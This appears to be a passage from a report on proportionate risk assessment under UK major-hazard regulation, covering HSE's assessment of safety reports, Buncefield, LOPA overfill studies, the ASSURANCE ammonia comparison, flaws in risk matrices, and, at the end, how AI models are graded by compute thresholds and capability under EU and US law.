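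When a report fails a criterion, the assessor writes a short "deficiency" statement that gives the page and paragraph, the fault and what the operator must supply. For the chlorine works, it might read: "The report gives no basis for calling vessel failure very unlikely. The operator must estimate the frequency and show how it would change if the relief valve failed." If the assessor wrote only that the risk assessment lacked depth, the operator might add 100 pages without correcting the fault.

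The assessors then meet to decide together how important each issue is for the inspection plan, and whether the operator's measures have reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. A team can notice problems that a single specialist would miss. For example, the predictive assessor may accept a low accident frequency that depends on a reliable shut-off valve, while the mechanical engineer knows that the operator has no programme for testing the valve.

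### What happens when the analysis is too shallow

Inspectors usually ask for more information, more analysis or both. According to *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* (Britton, 2003), the regulator must give the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time. HSE later set itself a target of four months for a revised report, or six if the changes are more significant. It tries to keep this office work short and spend more time on site, checking whether the plant matches the report.

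The first inspection takes place within six to nine months of the assessment. The operator should receive the inspector's report within four weeks of a visit, and HSE asks for a written reply within another four weeks, explaining how the operator will correct any breach of the law. If the operator fails to do so, HSE will "most probably" take enforcement action. An inspector may also recommend improvements beyond the legal minimum, but the operator need not make them, and HSE does not check whether it has. In England, HSE normally leads enforcement where the danger is to people, as *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences* sets out.

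On a site visit, an inspector can see whether a relief valve exists and read its test records, but can't see whether a vessel will fail once in 10,000 years or once in 100,000. Inspectors therefore have to find errors in the calculated frequencies mainly during the office assessment, which HSE tries to keep short.

The competent authority must prohibit operation if the measures to prevent or limit major accidents are seriously deficient. The manual distinguishes this from a significant omission in the safety report. These are HSE's mechanical engineering examples:

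| Potential serious deficiency in the measures | Possible significant omission from the report |
|---|---|
| No proactive maintenance and inspection of critical equipment that holds dangerous substances | No description, or too little detail, of the design standards for that equipment |
| No system for complying with the law on pressure systems | No explanation of how the operator looked for causes of leaks, such as corrosion |
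| No procedure for checking that modifications to critical equipment are safe | |

A shallow analysis usually belongs in the right-hand column. The plant may be safe although the operator has not shown it, so shutting it down at once could be disproportionate. But poor analysis and poor safety can be connected. An operator that never considered corrosion in its analysis may also have no programme for detecting it. HSE tells its engineers to raise any doubts about hazard identification early, partly because those doubts may support a finding of serious deficiency.

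### Conclusions on land, acceptance offshore

Offshore, HSE must accept the duty holder's safety case before a production installation can operate. On land, the authority gives the operator its conclusions on the safety report, but the law does not call this acceptance. The difference is small for a new chemical site, because the authority must assess the report before the site starts up. It is greater for a site already running, because the operator carries on working while the assessors read its revised report, and they are obliged to stop it only if they find a serious deficiency in the measures.

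A doubtful analysis therefore has different consequences in the two regimes. If HSE isn't convinced by the safety case for a new platform, production can't start until the company improves the case, and the company loses money every day it is delayed. A chemical plant can keep running while HSE and the company exchange letters about an unconvincing revised report, and the neighbours bear any extra risk.

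Because an offshore safety case must be accepted, companies have a strong reason to analyse risk thoroughly, but also a reason to do too much. A company that could lose months of production may pay for an unnecessary full QRA in case an assessor asks for one. This may help to explain the industry's heavy use of QRA in the 1990s.

### Judgement at Canvey Island

The Canvey Island studies show how much can depend on the regulator's judgement even after a thorough calculation. At the time of the first study in 1978, nobody had yet agreed what level of risk was acceptable for a major hazard.

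The highest individual risk that HSE accepted in the second study, in 1981, was about 3.5 in 100,000 a year. This is about a third of HSE's current upper limit for the public, but 35 times the level it now regards as broadly acceptable. If that risk had fallen about twentyfold, as the estimates did overall, it was originally about 7 in 10,000 a year, or seven times the current upper limit.

The twentyfold fall in estimated risk is hard to interpret because it combined the companies' improvements with advances in the methods of calculation. Better methods can correct an overestimate without making anyone safer. An inspector who sees a similar fall between two editions of a safety report should ask the operator to recalculate the old plant's risk with the new method, because comparing the old and new plants on the same method shows the real improvement.

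HSE conceded that others might "legitimately question" its view of acceptable risk, and said that nobody should automatically apply its conclusions to other places. It had good reason to say so, because the right decision can differ between sites with the same individual risk. Suppose 200 people near another site each face a risk of 3.5 in 100,000 a year, so the expected number of deaths is 0.007 a year. A £10,000 valve that halved the risk would be worth about £7,900 a year at HSE's current value for preventing a death. It would pay for itself in little more than a year, so the operator would have to fit it. At Canvey, the remaining options might have cost far more than they were worth.

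The disadvantage is that an operator cannot look up an earlier decision to find out what HSE will want. HSE tells its assessors that "consistency does not mean uniformity" and to take a similar approach in similar circumstances. It tries to achieve this through team decisions, model safety reports and shared experience. But two teams that follow the same approach can still disagree about whether a site needs a calculated frequency, so an operator with plants in two regions may have to do more work for one than the other.

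### The 2013 review and the right to challenge

In 2013 the government reviewed how the authority enforced COMAH, largely because of submissions from the chemical industry. The *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)*, from the business department of the time (BIS), concentrated on chemical manufacturing and storage, which made up about 25% of COMAH operators. The review was part of a much larger campaign against unnecessary regulation. Under the Red Tape Challenge, the government examined more than 21,000 rules and regulations between 2011 and 2013, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Making regulation work*.

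Companies generally thought highly of the inspectors and worked well with them. The government's reforms suggest that the procedures bothered them more. The government planned to integrate inspection regimes, give more support to companies considering expansion and set out "more transparent appeals mechanisms", according to the announcement quoted by RegPlus (2013), a blog about regulation. Chemical Industry Journal reported that the plans also included a review of paperwork and a summit with the industry. The same year, industry and the regulator set up the COMAH Strategic Forum, where, HSE says, they work together to raise standards.

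The review is better evidence about the burden on companies than about the depth of their risk assessments. The contributors were mainly trade bodies, businesses and the regulators. Companies have much more reason to complain about an inspector who asks for an unnecessary QRA than about one who accepts a weak analysis.

Operators can now challenge the authority's decisions through a formal procedure that HSE says the authority and industry developed together. It covers decisions meant to bring an operator into compliance with the law. An operator that thinks an inspector's demands are excessive should first say so at the feedback session after the inspection. If the inspector is not also the site's COMAH intervention manager, the official who coordinates its inspections, the operator can then go to that manager. If it is still unhappy, it can use the formal procedure.

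An operator's best argument against a demand for deeper analysis is usually specific, for instance that its worst accident cannot reach anyone outside the site, that it follows the recognised code, and that no plausible accident frequency would change its choice of safeguards. Because the procedure is for operators, it can correct an inspector only for asking too much, not too little. The nearest equivalent for a neighbour is to complain about the site. HSE says the authority investigates complaints about how COMAH sites operate.

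### A common guideline on harm to people

In 2020, seven years after the review, companies were still unsure what HSE expected, and trade associations representing COMAH businesses asked it to clarify how to assess the risk of harm to people. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (Neilson and Nicholls, 2021) explains that guidance existed but was scattered across textbooks, websites and journals. The sector had no guidance on some subjects, such as deciding whether a risk is tolerable, and some companies had adopted inappropriate methods. In September 2021, CDOIF, the forum that had produced the guideline on environmental risk, began work on one for human harm.

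Industry and the regulator describe the problem slightly differently. Neilson, who was HSE's head of major hazard risk assessment, and Nicholls, who ran the consultancy RAS, emphasise that companies had misinterpreted what HSE expected. RAS, writing in Chemical Industry Journal, also blames inconsistency "within the regulatory enforcement" by the competent authority. RAS helped develop the guideline and sells advice on following it, so it has an interest in stressing the need for one. But HSE's willingness to help write a common guideline suggests it also saw a real problem.

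One disputed method concerns shift work. If someone who never left a control room would face a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year, a worker on one of five teams, who is there a fifth of the time, faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. Some operators suggested dividing by the number of teams even after calculating an individual's risk. If the calculation already allows for the worker's absences, dividing again would give 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true risk. Neilson and Nicholls report that the working group agreed on a way to handle such divisions.

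HSE wrote *Reducing risks, protecting people*, the source of its risk limits, as a discussion of how it regulates, though it is commonly misunderstood as instructions for industry. The new guideline is meant to give operators a way to judge whether their own risks are tolerable. It covers serious injuries as well as deaths, which could bring more accidents into some assessments. For example, an operator would have to include a release of acid that would blind a worker but kill nobody.

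The draft was open for comment until 27 February 2026, according to a note of an industry meeting (Owens, 2025, *CATCH Major Hazards Network*). CDOIF had planned to publish the final version in the first half of 2026, but it had probably not done so by the end of November. In the summer issue of the Tank Storage Association's magazine (*TSA Insight Magazine Issue 26*, 2026), RAS wrote that the guidance "has arrived", but also that the working group was still revising it. In August the consultancy ESR Technology still described it as "forthcoming" on its website. HSE's list of COMAH guidance did not include it at the end of November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits CDOIF's environmental guideline.

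### From whether to quantify to how finely

The published outline of the guideline may change what "proportionate" means. In its older guides, HSE accepts that a simple site may not need to calculate any accident frequencies. In the outline that Neilson and Nicholls presented, the operator estimates a frequency for every major accident scenario it analyses, individually or through a representative set. It then adds the results to find the total individual risk to the most exposed workers and neighbours, and draws an FN curve for the whole site. The guideline covers every kind of COMAH business, from a simple petroleum gas store to a complex chemical works.

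On this outline, most sites would have to produce numbers, and proportionality would mainly determine how detailed they were. An operator could use a single published failure rate for a whole unit, such as a tanker loading bay, or analyse each piece of equipment, sub-assembly or component. It could use general failure data or its own records. It would also check how much each accident contributes to the total to see whether it had analysed that accident in enough detail.

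The following invented figures show how this could work. They give the most exposed neighbour's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

| Accident | First estimate | After closer study of the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Storage vessel fails | 80 | 30 |
| Pipe leaks | 25 | 25 |
| Tanker delivery goes wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 110 | 60 |

The first total is just over HSE's upper limit for the public, which is 100 in a million. Removing the tanker delivery's risk completely would leave the total at 105, still above the limit, so there is no point in studying the delivery more closely. A closer study of the vessel could change the conclusion.

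An operator could abuse this method by refining only the estimates it dislikes. If it restudied the vessel because the total was too high, but did not recheck a pipe estimate that might be too low, the total would tend to fall even if the site was no safer. Under the outline, an operator with an intolerable result should consider both the detail of its analysis and whether all the appropriate measures are in place. An inspector should therefore ask what new evidence reduced the vessel's figure from 80 to 30, and whether the operator examined the other two estimates as closely.

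For a simple site, the risk calculation can fit in a paragraph. Suppose a whisky company has ten warehouses, each with a serious fire once in 5,000 years on average, so the site has one once in 500 years. A worker who is on site for 20% of the year, splitting the time equally between the warehouses, has a 2% chance of being in the one that catches fire. If 1 in 4 people inside would die, the worker's risk of death is 1/500 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The operator would still need to justify the fire frequency.

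Describing accidents separately can hide their combined risk. An operator might reasonably describe ten accidents as "very unlikely" if each gives the same neighbour a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year. Together they give that neighbour a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the upper limit.

The change is not certain. COMAH itself does not require operators to calculate frequencies, operators can screen out scenarios that could not cause a major accident, and CDOIF may have softened the requirements after the consultation. But RAS expects the regulator to enforce compliance with the guideline. If HSE treats the guideline as good practice, the operator of a simple site could still assess its risks in words, but would have to show that this works at least as well as the guideline's approach.

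Offshore companies used an acceptable total risk to justify leaving out safeguards, which is a reason for caution. The outline offers some protection against this by requiring the operator to meet good practice first, then look for further measures even when the total risk is tolerable. Inspectors would have to enforce both steps, because a company that has just paid for a reassuring number may see little reason to continue.

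## Where the grading fails

The grading can go wrong if everyone mistakes a dangerous site for a simple one, or if an operator pays for a deep analysis that is no more accurate than a shallow one. Even when the analysis has the right depth, a company can still trust a reassuring number too much.

### Buncefield and the hazard that looked simple

Before the explosion at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire in December 2005, HSE's planning advice for land around petrol depots treated a large pool of burning fuel as the worst accident. Analysts expected petrol vapour to produce only a weak blast if it exploded in the open air, because a flame normally needs closely packed pipework or similar obstacles to speed it up. According to HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1*, no major hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated an explosion as severe as the one that happened.

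Early on Sunday 11 December, a tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed while filling from a pipeline. Its gauge had stuck, and a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the flow failed. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, a low cloud of vapour spread about 250 metres in all directions and then ignited. Damage in nearby car parks pointed to pressures of 700 to 1,000 millibars, where a standard method would have predicted 20 to 50. The fire burned for several days, and CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*, a law firm's summary, reports that 43 people were injured. Nobody died, but the neighbouring offices would have held far more people on a weekday.

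The official investigators at first accepted the common view among British experts that the Buncefield explosion was unprecedented. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* admits that they soon learned of incidents in other countries caused by large clouds of petrol vapour.

Neither of HSE's rules for choosing the depth of assessment would have caught the mistake. The onshore rule starts from the worst accident, which everyone had underestimated. The offshore rule also considers complexity, but storing petrol in tanks is simple and familiar. A full QRA would probably have missed the explosion too, because nobody had listed it as a possible accident. Even an analyst who included a vapour cloud might have modelled the wrong weather. In HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, British and American regulators found that a high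 proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in little or no wind. Analysts often model winds of 2 and 5 metres a second, so even hundreds of cases can leave out the most dangerous conditions.

In the specialists' defence, the physics was obscure. Seven months after the accident, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board was still uncertain why the explosion had been so violent. But an operator could have found out that petrol clouds had exploded elsewhere without understanding the mechanism. A search of foreign accident records would have cost much less than a QRA and been more useful.

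### What reviewers found in the overfill studies

After the Buncefield explosion, petrol depots had to analyse overfilling in more depth. A task group of industry and regulators proposed using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to work out how reliable each site's overfill protection had to be. UKOPA (2008), an association of pipeline operators, gives the deadline as June 2007, 18 months after the accident. HSE also reviewed its planning advice, and its *Response to the Buncefield incident* lists research on revised arrangements around large petrol depots.

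The new studies were deeper than what they replaced, but many were poor. For Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, HSE supplied 15 studies from upper-tier fuel sites. The reviewers, from HSE's own laboratory, examined a representative seven in detail and tabulated figures from all 15. They had no other knowledge of the sites, so they could find faults in the reasoning but not false statements about the plant. They found several:

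- The most common fault was to take figures from the tables in a technical standard without enough justification.
- None of the 15 studies explained how the company had looked for events that could start an overfill.
- Many companies treated safeguards as independent although they seemed to share a level gauge or a controller.
- Some counted the same advantage twice. For example, they used low staffing to reduce both the chance that anyone was nearby and the chance that anyone died.
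- Only one company tested how its conclusion would change if an input was wrong, and it varied just one input.

One company's figures show how much these faults matter. It expected something to go wrong during filling 0.95 times a year. It multiplied this by the chances that three safeguards would fail (0.4, 0.3 and 0.42) and a 0.4 chance of ignition. It also multiplied by 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. The result was 0.0019 a year, or about once in 520 years.

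The reviewers rejected the credits for training and emergency procedures, and removing them makes the frequency ten times higher. They also pointed out that one safeguard, an alarm on the tank's gauging system, cannot work if that system has failed. Gauge faults made up 0.7 of the 0.95 initial events. If the alarm also gets no credit for those, the frequency is 0.052 a year, or once in 19 years. Correcting these two errors of logic therefore raises the frequency by a factor of 27, though the true figure was probably lower than 0.052, because the reviewers thought the company had overstated how often the gauging system failed.

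Other companies were less cautious and often assumed that a gauge would fail about once in ten years. At Buncefield, the gauge on the tank that overflowed had stuck 14 times in just over three months, according to the regulators' later account, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*. That is about 50 times a year, or 500 times the common assumption. Most gauges are better maintained than that one, but an operator that takes its failure rate from a table won't find out if its own gauge fails unusually often.

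Most of the studies also did not properly allow for the area that a Buncefield-type explosion can affect, which was the main lesson of the accident. One company justified its estimate of the chance of ignition by citing the zones around its tanks where it controlled sparks and flames. The Buncefield cloud spread 250 metres, far beyond such zones, which typically extend several metres.

Even so, 11 of the 15 studies recommended new or better overfill protection, which the reviewers considered a good position given the problems they had found. The investigation had already recommended that such sites fit an automatic system separate from the tank gauge. With that as a minimum, a bad calculation could still lead a company to choose too weak a system, but it could hardly justify having none. The regulators and industry later published much fuller guidance in *Safety and environmental standards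 for fuel storage sites*, which has an appendix of more than 40 pages on applying LOPA to this one type of accident.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Inexperience explains some of the faults in the overfill studies, but experts also disagree widely. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven specialist teams, including one from HSE, analysed the same ammonia plant between 1998 and 2001.

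The plant could hold 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one tank and another 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones. Ammonia arrived by ship, road and pipeline. The organisers gave every team the same documents, arranged one site visit and answered questions. Each team then used its own methods to assess the accidents it had identified and a common list of 11. Six teams calculated frequencies, and the seventh counted how many separate barriers would have to fail.

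For some accidents, the highest estimated frequency was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The organisers then fixed some basic facts, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated. These are some of the results:

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
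| Ship's unloading connection fails | 1,400 | 615 |
| Road tanker's unloading connection fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Road tanker bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. Together these choices could change the answer by a factor of 39,000, but an operator could settle both by checking its own records. Lauridsen and colleagues acknowledge that the project therefore exaggerated how much disagreement to expect in a real safety report.

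They describe the remaining spread as mostly a factor of 10 to 100, with the road tanker's connection as the only exception. This understates the spread, because the factors for the ship's connection and the bursting tanker are also well above 100. The spread for the bursting tanker grew when the teams recalculated.

The estimates for the road tanker's connection show how a more detailed analysis can add uncertainty. One team divided the failure into four causes: a broken unloading arm, movement of the tanker, a defective flange, and a mistake in making the connection. General failure data existed only for the broken arm, so the team guessed the figures for the other three, and these guesses made up most of the total. The team's final estimate was 350 times the next highest.

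Lauridsen and colleagues call that estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but the other teams may have been too optimistic. HSE's failure rate for delivery hoses at an average site gives 0.00004 failures a year for the same ten deliveries, about seven times the second-highest estimate and a fiftieth of the highest. The comparison is rough because the teams' estimates were for a rigid arm, not a hose.

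The teams also disagreed about consequences. Their estimates of how far a lethal concentration would spread in light wind from a burst pressurised tank ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, they defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one considered only partial failure of the roof. Estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate after a spill from a ship onto water ranged from 8% to 60%.

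These differences affected the maps that planners use. Five teams produced contours that could be compared for an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The average radius was 125 metres for one team and 1,310 metres for another, so the larger zone covered 110 times the area. The average radii for 1 in a million were closer, at 820 to 1,676 metres.

The spread in risk estimates between teams undermines the use of calculated risk to choose the depth of analysis. The upper of HSE's old screening limits for potential loss of life (PLL) was 144 times the lower. Yet if a ship's unloading connection dominated the risk at a site, one competent team could place the site below the lower limit and another could place it above the upper one.

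An operator cannot rely on its own margin of error either. In an earlier European exercise on system reliability, each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. CORDIS, the EU's research database, also lists an earlier exercise on an ammonia store that aimed to find the sources and size of the uncertainties.

The teams agreed more on questions that did not need an exact number. All of them identified the most important hazards, and those that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. The team that counted barriers got a different ranking because it did not consider how strong each barrier was. The organisers had added a fictitious dense population to the site, and the teams that calculated societal risk agreed that it exceeded the Dutch limit. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the limit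 was 10 deaths and their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. An uncertain QRA can therefore support a decision when the result is far from the limit, or when the operator only needs to know which hazard to deal with first.

### Norway's common method

Norway is trying to reduce disagreement between analysts by standardising their work. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (Lager, 2026), written for the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection, aims to "reduce random variation due to data sources and methods". The guidelines recommend particular models for leaks and ignition, and fix assumptions about things an operator can't control. For example, the analyst must assume that members of the public stay where they are without shelter, and that any flammable cloud crossing the site boundary ignites.

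From 1 January 2027, Norway's roughly 200 major accident sites will have to present their risk as contours on a map, which makes numerical estimates compulsory. The analysis should still suit the degree of risk, so proportionality will affect how operators calculate risk but won't exempt them from calculating it. British industry's draft guideline on harm to people takes a similar approach.

ASSURANCE suggests that standardisation will help most with pipes and least with events that depend on human error. Standardisation can also hide a shared mistake, like the one British experts made about petrol depots before Buncefield. If every analyst uses the same faulty leak model, their results will agree and nobody will have a reason to investigate.

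The guidelines require the analyst to describe uncertainties but not to quantify them. A Norwegian planner may therefore see one line on the map where the ASSURANCE teams would have drawn circles from 125 to 1,310 metres in radius. Lager's reason for using best estimates is sound, since combining cautious assumptions makes it hard to see which accidents matter most. But a planner deciding whether to allow a school just outside the line also needs to know how far the line could move.

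### Wrong rankings in a risk matrix

An operator might hope to avoid false precision by using bands instead of exact figures. However, a risk matrix can put two accidents in the wrong order even when the analyst has placed both correctly. In the example matrix for the tanker delivery, two rows meet at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Consider two accidents in the column for 1 to 10 deaths:

- Accident A kills 1 person once in 9,000 years. Its PLL is 0.00011 and the matrix rates it "high".
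- Accident B kills 10 people once in 11,000 years. Its PLL is 0.00091 and the matrix rates it "medium".

B is about eight times worse, but an operator that deals with "high" risks first would start with A.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that this is a general problem. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry. Points with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, frequency × severity = constant. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across them. Wherever two neighbouring cells have different ratings, some points in the lower-rated cell have a higher risk than some points in the higher-rated one.

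Cox therefore required only that every risk in the top category be greater than every risk in the bottom one. A matrix that meets this requirement cannot have a top-rated cell beside a bottom-rated one, so it needs at least three ratings. With two further consistency rules and scales that start at zero, a three-by-three matrix with three ratings has only one valid pattern. The left column and bottom row are low, the top right cell is high and the other three cells are medium.

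The matrix gives its worst results when severe accidents are rare and minor ones frequent, which is normal at a hazardous site. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with "low" below 0.5, and that every accident satisfies frequency = 0.75 − severity. An accident with a severity of 0.375 also has a frequency of 0.375. The matrix rates it low because both values are low, and its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.141. An accident with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65 and is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

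Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the objection on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Yet the matrix put none of the real infections in the wrong order across its categories, and the researchers found an error only after adding invented cases. The "low" category did, however, cover a thousandfold range of risk. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

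Primatech, a process safety consultancy, argues that careful design can prevent reversed rankings. This is true for the extremes, and in the tanker matrix, for instance, a "low" accident can't have a higher PLL than a "high" one. But no design can prevent reversals between neighbouring categories if an accident may lie anywhere within its cell. An operator can reasonably use a matrix to find the few accidents that need urgent attention, but should compare the estimates when two accidents are close to a boundary.

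### Analysis as an excuse for inaction

A company can also misuse a competent analysis. *Good Practice and Pitfalls in Risk Assessment* (Gadd, Keeley and Balmforth, 2003), which HSE published as research report RR151, lists common mistakes. Several help a company avoid spending money. It may carry out an assessment to justify a decision it has already made, or split a dangerous job between several workers so that each one's risk looks small. It may also do a detailed QRA without first checking whether good practice already answers the question, or complete the assessment and ignore the results.

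Another pitfall is the "reverse ALARP" argument, in which a company uses cost-benefit analysis to justify removing a safeguard it already has. One weakness of this argument is that the company can't recover what it spent on installation. At the average site, buying, testing and maintaining the shut-off valve for the tanker delivery for 20 years cost 7.7 times the value of the deaths it prevented. Removing an installed valve saves only the upkeep of £1,000 a year, not the £30,000 paid for installation. The benefit lost is £326 a year, so the ratio falls to 3.1. A company might therefore have a case for never buying the valve but a poor case for removing it.

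Three of the 15 overfill studies concluded that the site's existing systems already met the company's risk target. Chambers and colleagues did not show that these conclusions were wrong, but a weak study is not a good basis for deciding against new protection.

The best-known British example of a safety case written as paperwork comes from military aviation, outside HSE's two regimes. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot air duct, and that the danger came from decades-old design features.

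BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with a Ministry of Defence team in charge and QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called this the best opportunity to prevent the accident. But those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. When BAE Systems handed over its reports, about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified.

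With Nimrod, familiarity made a complex hazard look simple, as it had at Buncefield, and the safety case then confirmed what everyone already believed. A longer document would not have helped, since Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in general for being too long and relying too much on outside contractors. He wanted to keep them but make them short, proportionate, easy to understand and written mainly by the people who operate the equipment.

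RR151 and the Nimrod Review show that companies and public bodies misuse risk assessment, but not how often. Their findings are consistent with the account of HSE's former offshore director, who saw companies use QRA to justify leaving out safeguards.

### Where more calculation would not help

The analysis at Buncefield left out the dangerous explosion, so more quantification would not have corrected the mistake. To avoid such omissions, an operator should not choose a shallow assessment just because a hazard is familiar. It should first search for accidents at similar sites worldwide and consider what its whole stock could do in the worst conditions, even if it believes such an accident can't happen. A surprising accident anywhere in the industry is a reason to reconsider the depth of assessment at every similar site.

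More work helps resolve disagreement between analysts only if better evidence exists. Measuring a pipe removes uncertainty, but dividing an unloading failure into four causes and guessing three of them does not. Before paying for a deeper study, the operator should repeat its calculation with the highest and lowest plausible inputs. If the decision stays the same, the operator can stop there. If the decision changes and no better data are available, the operator should take precautions, as the offshore industry's framework recommends for its most uncertain decisions.

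More calculation can worsen the misuse of analysis, because a detailed study gives a company more assumptions to adjust and is harder for workers and inspectors to challenge. A better defence is for the company to meet good practice first and then, before anyone calculates the risk, write down which results would lead it to do more. If no result would change its plans, the company does not need a deeper assessment, and an inspector should ask why it wants one.

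## Sorting AI systems by the depth of assessment they need

Governments and AI companies already grade AI systems by danger. A model in a higher grade needs more testing, more documents or stronger safeguards, much as an upper-tier chemical site needs a safety report. But a chemical site's grade depends on measurable quantities, such as tonnes of chlorine. An AI model has no comparable quantity, and nobody can mark on a map the area where it might hurt people, so legislators and companies have had to find substitutes for these measures.

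### Substitutes for tonnage

The nearest thing to an inventory is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold, though the resulting model may be hardly more dangerous.

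Before training starts, a developer knows how much compute it will use, and an official can easily check the figure. But compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. Developers keep getting more ability from the same compute, and a small model can acquire much of a large one's skill by training on its answers.

Tests of dangerous capability are a closer equivalent to a plant's worst-case death toll. A developer might test how much a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Such tests can take weeks of experts' time, and developers can't run them until the model exists. A dangerous model can also get a low score because the testers gave it too little time or too few tools.

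The possible damage also depends on autonomy and access to tools. A model that only answers questions can do harm only if a person acts on its advice, but the same model can do harm directly if it has a web browser, a company's passwords and permission to run programs. Whoever deploys the model can change its tools in an afternoon, so a grade based on them can soon go out of date.

The number of users resembles the population around a plant. It is a good guide to harms that fall on users, such as bad medical advice, but not to deliberate misuse, since one customer with a biological weapon could kill people who have never used the model.

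For AI systems, novelty replaces the offshore criterion of complexity, because a developer understands a small update better than a new design. The lifecycle stage matters because a model can cause harm during training or testing, before it has any customers.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute should be used as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, but not used alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The depth of that study should then depend mainly on capability, access and novelty.

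### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both use compute as the filter. They attach these duties to it:

| Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|
| EU: any general-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU: a model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
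| California: a "frontier" model, above 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model and reports of critical safety incidents |
| California: a frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million | Also a published safety framework, assessments of catastrophic risk, and regular summaries to the state of the risks from internal use |

The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can put a model below it in the higher class. In making that decision, the Commission may consider the model's capabilities, autonomy, tools and number of users, which cover most of the substitutes above.

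California defines catastrophic risk partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. HSE's criterion for a major industrial site also starts at 50 deaths but, unlike California's definition, includes a frequency. COMAH has no equivalent of California's revenue test, which spares small companies the cost of the extra analysis even though their models can be as dangerous as those of large companies. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* lists cyberattacks, evading human control and weapons of mass destruction among the risks that large developers must assess.

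New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days California usually allows.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's rules. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a developer estimates the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk and may give the result in words, in a matrix or in numbers. The code therefore allows all three types of assessment that HSE describes.

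The code also requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The developer must show comparable results on benchmarks (standard tests) and no known difference that would raise the risk. The developer can then skip the independent evaluation that the code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such a model is exempt from the published summaries. HSE makes a similar allowance for standard designs offshore.

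### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Companies had written their own frameworks before these laws, and those frameworks grade models mainly by dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for the legislation.

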